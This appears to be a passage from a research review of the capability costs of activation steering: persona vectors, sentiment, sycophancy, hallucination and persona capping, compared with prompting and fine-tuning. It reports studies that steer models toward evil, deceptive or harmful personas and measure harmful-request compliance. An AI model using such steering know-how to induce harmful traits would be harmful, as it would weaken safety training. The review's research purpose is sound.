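Sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal can't be fairly ranked by the last column. The sycophancy studies have no benchmark scores, and the truthfulness result comes from a model with little MMLU knowledge to lose. Steering toward refusal and steering away from it were done with different methods. O'Brien and colleagues and Goyal and Daumé III both used Llama 3.1 8B, but its unsteered GSM8K score was 79 percent in one study and 45 percent in the other, so they did not test it the same way. A fair ranking would need the same method, model and benchmarks for all three behaviors, with each steered until users noticed about the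 same amount of change.

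## What it costs to steer persona traits, emotion and sentiment

Steering a persona, an emotion or a sentiment changes the tone of a whole reply, so it has more chances to interfere with the content than an edit that only makes a model open with a refusal. The measured losses range from almost nothing to about 40 points. Some of the largest and smallest losses come from steering the same personality traits, so the trait alone can't explain the differences.

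### How a persona vector is made

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic way to build a steering vector for any trait that someone can put into words. From the name of a trait, such as "evil", and a short description, the software generates system prompts that bring out the trait and others that suppress it. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt. The standard set-up has five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which gives 200 replies. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

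v = average(replies that show the trait) − average(replies that do not)

CAA records activations at a single answer letter, while a persona vector averages them over all the tokens of a written reply. The persona vector should therefore capture tone better, but it may also capture other differences between the two sets of replies, such as length.

The researchers studied mainly evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, which gave the models all three traits, and then tried to remove the traits.

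### Steering after training and during training

Subtracting the persona vector while the fine-tuned model wrote its replies reversed the change in personality. It also made the model "less intelligent", in Anthropic's words, and could lower its MMLU score.

The researchers then tried adding the vector during fine-tuning, which they call preventative steering. Because the evil vector already pushes the model toward the flawed data, the weights need to change less in that direction. The researchers remove the vector after training. The weights still change and the finished model runs without steering, so this is not activation steering in the usual sense. Anthropic reports little or no loss on MMLU.

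One reader disputed that claim, taking the researchers' figure to show that the evil vector, at a coefficient of 1, lowered the evil score from about 90 to 50 percent and MMLU from about 58 to 50 percent. That drop in MMLU would be about a quarter of the model's above-chance score. But the figure has one panel for steering after training and another for steering during training, and the reader didn't say which one they meant.

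The numbers probably come from the panel on steering after training, whose caption says this method can degrade general capabilities. The other panel's caption says steering during training preserves them better. In a separate check, the researchers added the evil vector at a coefficient of 3 while training Qwen on correct medical advice. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 after the same training without steering and 72.4 before any training. So steering can probably cause a loss of this size, as the reader thought, but the loss probably shouldn't be counted against steering during training.

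An outside test supports this reading, although it didn't include the evil vector. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added sycophancy and hallucination vectors at one layer during fine-tuning, with coefficients from 0 to 3. For any one model and trait, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across the coefficients. The table gives the trait score at a coefficient of 3 and the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded. Trait scores started between 89 and 100 percent.

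| Model | Trait | Trait score at 3 | Harmful requests that succeeded, at 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

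In most rows, the models lost little knowledge or reasoning ability, but they also kept most of the unwanted trait. Steering worked best on sycophancy in Llama, where the trait score fell by more than 60 points and MMLU hardly changed.

The last column shows a large side effect that was not reflected in MMLU scores. Steering against hallucination during training reduced the models' compliance with harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination, perhaps because it counteracted damage from the fine-tuning data. Steering against sycophancy, however, increased Llama's compliance with harmful requests. Each result comes from a single training run.

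Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models during use. This pushed every trait score below 6 percent, and the text stayed coherent except when they steered Llama against hallucination, where coherence fell to 40 percent. They didn't run MMLU on these steered models, and the original models had much less of each trait to remove, so the two methods can't be compared at the same reduction in a trait.

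### Newly taught facts

The Anthropic researchers did make a comparison at equal effect in a follow-up experiment. They taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, using 20 differently worded questions and answers for each. The training also made the model more prone to hallucinate. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't distinguish new facts from invented ones because its earlier training supports neither.

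They then steered until the hallucination score was back to its level before the facts were taught, about 20 out of 100.

| Condition | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 6% |
| After training, no steering | – | 93% |
| Vector subtracted during use | 2.0 | 37% |
| Vector added during training | 1.25 | 79% |

Subtracting the vector during use removed 64 percent of what the model had gained from training, while adding it during training removed 16 percent. The first method also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while the second hardly changed them. Because both methods reduced hallucination by the same amount, this comparison is stronger evidence for steering during training than the MMLU curves alone.

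Subtracting a vector during use doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps the facts and would again answer 93 percent of the questions correctly if the operator switched the steering off. The 14 points lost with steering during training, however, are built into the weights.

Suppressing hallucination may reduce a model's performance more than suppressing most other traits. In the first CAA tests, subtracting the hallucination vector caused the largest fall in MMLU score of any edit. A vector that separates invented answers from careful ones probably also contains some of the model's tendency to commit to an answer, which the model needs to state facts it has learned.

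### Incoherent text with a normal MMLU score

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate, and a chronically helpless "loser". Hallucination was again the exception, as MMLU scores for the other five stayed within 0.5 percent of their original level, even at strengths where the model's writing had already become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, declined modestly, but only after the writing had begun to lose coherence.

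MMLU scores may have been stable because Izawa and colleagues steered only the tokens of the reply, and an MMLU reply can be a single letter. If so, as in Bhandari and Wade's last-token test, we can infer very little from a flat score about a persona that has to last for several paragraphs.

To find the source of the damage, Izawa and colleagues then tracked the persona vector through the layers. In each model, its direction changed sharply after one attention layer and then stayed the same. Within that layer, three attention heads contributed most to the vector for every persona. Switching these heads off in Qwen made a prompted persona much weaker, but coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same.

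They compared steering only these heads with steering the residual stream, measuring the highest average persona score, out of 100, that each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. When making Qwen humorous, steering the three heads scored 61, while steering the stream at the end of the layer, the usual place to steer, scored 18. The heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

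Izawa and colleagues attribute the damage to steering the residual stream, which mixes information of every kind, so that a push there also amplifies noise unrelated to the persona. But the location itself can't be the whole reason. A head's output passes through a fixed matrix and joins the stream, so steering three heads changes the stream by

α · (v₁W₁ + v₂W₂ + v₃W₃)

where α is the strength, vᵢ is the vector added to head i, and Wᵢ is the matrix that carries the head's output into the stream. This is a constant vector, and adding it directly to the stream just after that attention layer would have exactly the same effect. The improvement must therefore come largely from a cleaner vector, one that leaves out whatever the rest of the network contributed to the difference between the two sets of replies. This agrees with the finding by Luo and colleagues that much of the damage depends on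 the direction of the push.

Steering the residual stream after the attention layer sometimes worked better than steering attention heads. For the three harmful traits in Llama, it amplified the trait more at the same coherence. In some of the harmful cases, it also lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less. Harmful personas may depend on more of the network than tone of voice does.

### Anger, evangelism and conspiracy theories

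*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* steers Gemma 2 2B with vectors for anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories, and averages the benchmark scores over these vectors. The averages stay flat below a steering strength of about 50 and then drop sharply. Because the scores are averaged, we can't tell whether steering toward anger lowers them more than steering toward evangelism.

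The flat range is useful only if a strength below 50 changes behavior enough, and the paper's examples suggest that it may not. With the paper's new method, the best combination of behavior and coherence came at strength 80 for a love vector on the same 2B model and at 120 for a conspiracy vector on the 9B model. The benchmarks did not cover these exact combinations, but if the 2B model's curve applies to the love vector, accuracy would already be falling quickly at strength 80.

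The test also used only the first five questions from each MMLU subject, 285 in all. If 10 percent of answers flip, a sample that size can reliably reveal only drops of about 5 points or more. MMLU-Pro had about half as many questions, so the slight rise in its score at low strengths is probably noise, though the paper suggests that weak steering might help the model. At the highest strengths, MMLU scores were near zero, which is below chance, so the model had evidently stopped giving readable answers.

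### Sentiment in summaries

Comparing a summary with its source can reveal a kind of damage that exam questions can't. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun and colleagues steered 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters while the models summarized conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built each steering vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts, much as in CAA.

Steering changed sentiment easily. On a scale from −1 to 1, a 1B Llama model's news summaries averaged −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. An 8B Llama model's summaries stayed equally similar to human-written ones at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then became less similar. Quality fell substantially in all the models beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. If the 1B model resembles the others, the largest gains in sentiment come just before the text gets much worse.

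As sentiment steering got stronger, the models first invented facts that suited the requested tone, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then repeated words associated with the sentiment. Steering for readability, which affects style more than content, produced far fewer invented facts.

Automatic scores can easily miss the first stage. Braun and colleagues measured similarity partly by counting the words that a summary shares with a human one, and a single false clause hardly changes that count. The stable range from −1.5 to 1.5 is therefore good evidence that the summaries stayed readable and on topic, but weaker evidence that they stayed true. Bhandari and Wade measured a modest loss on GSM8K when steering sentiment, but that result doesn't establish whether steered summaries stay true either, since an arithmetic problem gives a model steered toward positive sentiment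 little opportunity to invent good news.

Steering toward toxicity had a worse trade-off. In the 8B Llama model, quality dropped at strengths above 1, but the summaries did not become toxic until about 2, because safety training had made toxic text hard to produce. Braun and colleagues also tried leaving a token unsteered if its activations already matched the target better than the average example. This preserved more of the text's quality but weakened control.

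### Holding a model to its default persona

Steering can also keep a model from changing its persona. *The Assistant Axis* project began from the observation that chat models drift away from their usual helpful manner in some conversations, especially emotional ones and philosophical ones about AI. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) defines a direction v that runs from the model's average activations when it plays other roles to its average activations as the default assistant. The method, called activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the position along this direction:

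x′ = x − min(x · v − τ, 0) · v

The formula raises any activations x below τ to exactly τ and leaves the rest unchanged. Unlike CAA, capping therefore shifts activations only by the amount they fall short of τ.

The researchers capped activations in eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B at every token. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. They report no loss on IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, and some settings improved the scores slightly. GSM8K and IFEval require written answers, so these results are better evidence than a multiple-choice test alone.

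The result probably looks somewhat better than it should. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and minimums and picked the one with the best trade-off between harmful replies and the total change on the four benchmarks. They then reported scores from the same benchmarks, so some of the chosen setting's success may be luck. The samples of 1,400 MMLU-Pro and 1,000 GSM8K questions were also too small to reliably detect losses below about 2.5 points if 10 percent of answers flipped.

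The loss may be small only in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built the same direction for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Its overlap with the English direction ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili (1 means identical). In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state lay below the English minimum, so capping would alter normal replies as well as those that had drifted. The change would be largest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure the effect on knowledge or reasoning, and the English benchmark scores can't substitute for that measurement.

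### Does a style cost less when it suits the task?

These differences may arise because a style lowers accuracy only slightly when it suits the task, but much more when it distracts from the task. Exam questions call for a helpful assistant, so holding a model to that persona should barely lower its accuracy. This explanation would also fit the results of Sprejer and colleagues, in which concise replies kept most of their accuracy and humorous ones lost about half.

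If the explanation is right, steering a trait in opposite directions should help different tasks, whereas damage from the intervention itself should lower scores in both directions. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) reports scores for 14 social and personal abilities with neuroticism lowered, unchanged and raised. The table shows the scores for five of these abilities, in percent.

| Ability | Neuroticism lowered | Unsteered | Neuroticism raised |
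|---|---|---|---|
| Creative skill | 48 | 63 | 72 |
| Social warmth | 47 | 50 | 56 |
| Rule-following | 61 | 56 | 46 |
| Detail management | 63 | 50 | 49 |
| Information processing | 50 | 47 | 36 |

Lowering neuroticism improved 11 of the 14 abilities and made the other three worse, which is hard to explain as general damage. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) found similar trade-offs. Steering toward agreeableness helped with managing conflict but slightly hurt tasks that require self-assertion, and steering toward openness helped creativity but hurt structured tasks.

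These results support the task-fit explanation for social tasks, but judging by the scores, the creativity test may have had only about 30 questions, so the rise from 63 to 72 percent may represent two or three answers. Some of the abilities are also close to the trait itself. For example, a model steered to be anxious should do badly on questions about regulating confidence, which is more an intended effect than a side effect.

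Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, raised and lowered each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They did this by changing the activations of individual neurons linked to each trait. On average, each of the ten resulting personas raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points and lowered scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The largest BBH loss was 39.5 points, for the low-extraversion persona.

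Task fit can't explain why high and low extraversion both made reasoning worse. Most likely the intervention does some damage whatever the trait, and the trait increases or reduces that damage. Averaged over models and benchmarks, high openness scored 11.2 points above low openness, and high extraversion 10.4 points above low extraversion, so the choice of trait affected performance. The effects on reasoning almost vanished in a 14B model.

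The gain on IFEval may be due more to format than to personality. Without steering, the 14B Qwen model scored lower on IFEval than the 7B model, which suggests that something other than ability limited the scores.

Chen and colleagues also tried choosing personas to match each question. They found the most similar earlier question and recommended every persona that had answered it correctly. On one reasoning benchmark, this beat the best single persona by about 25 points. But they counted a success whenever at least one recommended persona was right, which gives the method several attempts at each question. The gain therefore doesn't show that anyone could pick the right persona in advance.

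Steering the same five traits lowered scores far less in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which added vectors to the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, one of the models Chen and colleagues used. The largest losses were 2.2 points on MMLU and 6 points on ARC-Challenge, although the edits clearly changed the model's answers to personality questionnaires. The paper reports using 500 ARC questions, but every score is an exact multiple of 2 percent, which suggests that only 50 were used and that a 6-point loss would be three questions. These figures rule out a collapse like the one on BBH, at least for multiple-choice questions, but they are too imprecise to show which traits suit which test.

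How unusual a persona is may matter as much as how well it suits the task. Izawa and colleagues found that text became incoherent sooner when they steered a model toward an extreme persona than when they steered it back toward neutral, and the 50-behavior study by Bas and Novak found that personality traits tolerated less steering than simple style cues. On exam questions, the two explanations mostly make the same prediction, because a comedian's manner is both unusual for a chatbot and unhelpful for physics. Testing a rare but careful persona, such as a pedantic Victorian schoolmaster, would distinguish them. If task fit is the reason, steering toward the schoolmaster should reduce accuracy only slightly, even at strengths where the comedian persona fails.

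## Whether prompting or training for the same behavior costs less

A model steered to make jokes while answering physics questions may score lower because the jokes distract it from the physics, or because steering has disturbed its activations. Prompting the model to joke instead helps separate these causes. Suppose, for illustration, that steering lowers accuracy by 10 points, while a prompt that makes the replies equally funny lowers it by 3. The jokes would then account for about 3 points of the loss, and the disturbed activations for the other 7.

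The comparison is fair only if both methods change behavior by the same amount, but Sprejer and colleagues' prompts changed it much less than Auto Steer did.

### Nineteen steering methods against a prompt

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces SteerScope, a set of tests that plots how strongly a target appears in a model's replies against the side effects. It compares 23 methods on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2: 19 forms of activation steering, two prompts and two kinds of training. The targets are 500 concepts, mostly topics for the model to bring into its replies. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the training data, which consists of 72 pairs of replies for each concept, with the concept present in one reply and absent from the other.

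GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2. The researchers then combined eleven side effects into one figure:

composite side effect = (1/11) · Σ (worsening on each measure ÷ range of that measure)

Four of the eleven measures test ability: MMLU, MATH, IFEval and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The others are TruthfulQA, the reply's fluency, its relevance to the user's instruction, two measures of social bias, how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones. A composite of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by an average of 10 percent of their range.

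The main prompting method, Prompt Steering, uses an instruction that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for each concept. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than these instructions without a larger composite side effect. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

The next table shows three of the ratings, each on the scale from 0 to 2, for selected methods in a separate test on up to 50 concepts with English instructions. DiffMean adds an average activation difference, as CAA does. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains small matrices added to the model's weights, while full fine-tuning trains all the weights.

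| Method | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Fluency lost, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed simple prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
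| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

DiffMean, the kind of vector used in most of the studies of lost ability, did far worse than Prompt Steering on all three ratings. A-PSR is harder to compare with the prompt because it expressed the concepts more strongly but made the replies less relevant.

Lower relevance and fluency explain only a small part of A-PSR's composite. If the ratings in the table hold for all 500 concepts, the other nine measures must have worsened by an average of about 10 points on the 2B model and 13 on the 9B model. The composite doesn't separate lost knowledge or mathematics from increased bias or unsafe behavior. In Yang and colleagues' separate plots of the ability tests, some steering methods did better than Prompt Steering on particular tests, so prompting may not be the less damaging choice for every ability.

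### A million sets of weights

Giving all eleven measures equal weight is an arbitrary choice, so the researchers recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. They checked whether any other method, at any strength, expressed the concepts more strongly than Prompt Steering with a smaller composite. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method did so in 99.83 percent of draws on the 2B model and 99.92 percent on the 9B model. In a second version, which concentrated the weight on a few measures, the figures were 88.61 and 92.07 percent.

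These results show that the conclusion did not come from weighting the tests equally, but they are a weak test of whether it holds for ability alone. In the first version, only about 860 of a million draws would give the four ability tests more than 80 percent of the weight. Other methods beat Prompt Steering in about 1,700 draws on the 2B model, so it could have lost in all 860 without changing the overall result. A direct check would use a composite of only the four ability tests.

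### Topics, easy problems and well-written prompts

The results may overstate how well prompts control traits, because a topic is unusually easy to request in a prompt. The model only has to mention the topic, whereas avoiding sycophancy requires it to detect when it is deferring to the user.

The researchers also used different tasks to measure concepts and abilities, rating concepts in replies to open-ended instructions but testing knowledge with exam questions. A prompted model may ignore the requested topic when it answers an exam question, whereas most steering methods change the activations whatever the task. This difference would help an operator who wants to keep the model's mathematical ability intact, but it means that prompting and steering may not have produced equal amounts of the behavior during the exams.

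The mathematics test used only Level 1 problems, the easiest in MATH, so it provides limited evidence about difficult reasoning. Using easy problems probably doesn't favor prompting, though, because harder problems need longer solutions, which give a steering vector more tokens at which to cause an error.

The steering methods that act at a single layer all used layer 20, which is about 77 percent of the way through the 2B model and 48 percent of the way through the 9B model. A different layer might have reduced their side effects.

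The quality of the prompt also matters, since good steering can reduce a reply's relevance less than a crude prompt does. The fixed simple prompt was an instruction to include the topic even if the answer made no sense. On the 9B model, it raised the concept rating about as much as A-PSR did but reduced relevance more than twice as much.

### Copying the effect of a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, developed A-PSR by studying how a prompt changes a model's activations. They ran the same reply through the model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas CAA adds the same vector to every token it steers. Their method learns how hard to push at each token:

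x′ = x + α · max(0, w · x + b) · v

Here v is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned values used to compute the push from the current activations. A-PSR applies this at every layer and is trained to make the steered activations as similar as possible to the prompted ones.

They tested it on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), which makes their results more relevant to behavioral steering than results on topics. For each steering method, they estimated the trait score at the strength where its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

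| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Average activation difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

At equal coherence, the usual kind of steering vector produced at most half as much of the trait as a prompt did, while A-PSR matched or beat the prompt. Much of the usual damage to coherence therefore comes from the way the vector acts rather than the traits themselves. But Heyman and Vandeputte did not measure knowledge or mathematics, and they steered toward these traits, while most operators would want to steer away from them.

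*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that the comparison also depends on how specific the request is. It covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting kept a combined score of about 3.0 at every level. An average-difference vector scored 2.76 at the broadest level but only 0.07 at the most detailed. RePS, which trains the vector directly, fell from 2.94 to 1.72 between the same two levels. Steering may therefore be competitive with prompting for making a model generally cheerful, but much less so for a particular kind of cheerfulness.

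### Prompts can lower accuracy too

A prompt leaves the model's computation intact but can still reduce its accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) prompted models to act as experts. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6 percent to 68.0 percent with the shortest expert descriptions and to 66.3 percent with the longest, a loss of 11 percent of the above-chance score. On MT-Bench, coding scores also fell, but scores for writing and information extraction rose.

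Longer descriptions also changed behavior more. A persona that monitors safety raised the refusal rate on a jailbreak benchmark by 8.9 points with its shortest description and 17.7 points with its longest. Prompt length may therefore involve a trade-off similar to that of steering strength, although the safety and MMLU results come from different personas.

*Principled Personas* (2025) found more favorable results for persona prompts. Expert personas usually improved performance or left it unchanged, though irrelevant details, such as a name or a color, often lowered it, even in the largest models. Researchers should therefore also measure the loss from the prompt and subtract it before attributing the remaining loss to the intervention.

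### Score gains at low strength

Some weak interventions in the SteerScope tests raised scores on measures they did not target, including MMLU. To check whether any small disturbance would do this, Yang and colleagues reversed the steering directions on the 2B model. Some of the MMLU gains disappeared and others became losses. Similarly, in the first CAA tests, adding most vectors produced small apparent gains and subtracting them produced losses.

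The researchers conclude that the gains come from a connection between the concept and the ability being tested. A simple approximation shows how such a connection could produce both the gain and its reversal. For a small steering strength c,

change in score ≈ a · c − b · c²

Reversing the vector changes the sign of the first term, but the second term lowers the score in either direction. For example, if a = 2 and b = 4, a strength of 0.25 raises the score by 0.25 points, a strength of −0.25 lowers it by 0.75, and a strength of 1 lowers it by 2. A small gain at low strength is therefore not evidence that stronger steering is safe.

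It is less clear why steering toward a topic would improve exam scores at all. The study's MMLU scores average over 500 mostly unrelated concepts, so a consistent gain probably comes from something the vectors share, such as a general push toward giving an answer. The steered model may then be better at choosing answer letters without knowing more about the subjects.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank training

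Training did not do better than prompting in the same study. In the reweighting test, when the weights were close to equal, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning ever expressed the concepts more strongly than Prompt Steering while also having a smaller composite. On the 2B model, LoRA raised the concept rating slightly more than the prompt did but lowered relevance almost three times as much. On the 9B model, the prompt was better on all three ratings.

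A-PSR beat full fine-tuning on all three ratings in both models. On the 9B model, it raised the concept rating by 1.41 points, compared with 0.82 for LoRA, with about the same loss of relevance and fluency. On the 2B model, it raised the concept rating more than LoRA did but also lost more relevance.

Training reduced relevance more in other languages. When users wrote to the 9B model in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, LoRA's average loss of relevance rose from 0.19 to 0.51, while A-PSR's rose from 0.20 to 0.27 and Prompt Steering's from 0.04 to 0.08.

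These results are weak evidence about training in general. The researchers trained each LoRA for 24 passes over the same 72 replies, all of which contained the concept, so no example trained the model to keep its ordinary behavior. LoRA also worked less well on the larger model, where the learning rate was more than five times higher, which suggests that better settings might have helped. For full fine-tuning, the ratings in the table cover only 13 concepts on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B.

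In a different task, fine-tuning did slightly better than steering. Maraia and colleagues compared ways of making models judge arguments by logic instead of plausibility. In English, Qwen2.5 7B scored 95.0 with steering and 98.6 with fine-tuning, while Gemma 2 9B scored 98.3 and 98.8. Prompting the models to reason step by step gave only 81.7 for Qwen and 69.9 for Gemma. These scores measure the intended skill, so they don't show which method preserved more knowledge. This steering edit sharply lowered accuracy in factual subjects.

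Training and steering can also be combined. In Anthropic's experiments, applying a persona vector during fine-tuning preserved more knowledge than subtracting it afterward.

### When a prompt is not enough

The case for steering is stronger when the request goes against what the model usually does. Zhu and Zhu found that prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a final answer in a box, which models tend to do anyway. Steering worked better for refusing harmful requests and for giving the final answer in plain text when the model would usually box it.

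Sycophancy may be another such case. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it. Steering the attention heads was more effective than the other approaches tested, including a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful. But the study uses MMLU and ARC questions to measure sycophancy, so those results don't show how much general ability the model lost under steering.

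In the 50-behavior study by Bas and Novak, steering scored slightly higher than prompting on Llama 3.1 8B for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) and for misbehavior such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse at impersonating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), probably because a steering vector can't supply biographical facts about someone like Marie Curie. Steering also lowered the average relevance of replies to 44, compared with about 80 for prompting, so prompting may have given more useful replies even where steering produced more of the trait.

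An operator can also combine prompting with steering. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on formatting instructions, such as how to lay out a reply. With prompting alone, models followed 62 to 86 percent of the instructions, depending on the model. Adding a single-layer version of their steering method raised this to between 83 and 93 percent but lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. The combination may therefore be worthwhile when the format is essential.

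Steering also gives finer control than prompting, because an operator can raise a coefficient gradually, while rewording a prompt has less predictable effects. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), three personality traits rose steadily with the steering coefficient. That result excludes settings that raised perplexity by more than 50 percent. This limit is loose, so the usable range may be narrower for tasks that need accuracy.

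This control can fail when the prompt and the vector conflict. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that raising the steering coefficient moved a model's personality-test answers in a consistent direction, though in steps. When the prompt described an extroverted character, however, steering had no observable effect. Herbster and colleagues did override a deceptive prompt, but MMLU scores fell 16 points under their strongest method, so overriding a prompt may be possible mainly at the settings that reduce ability most.
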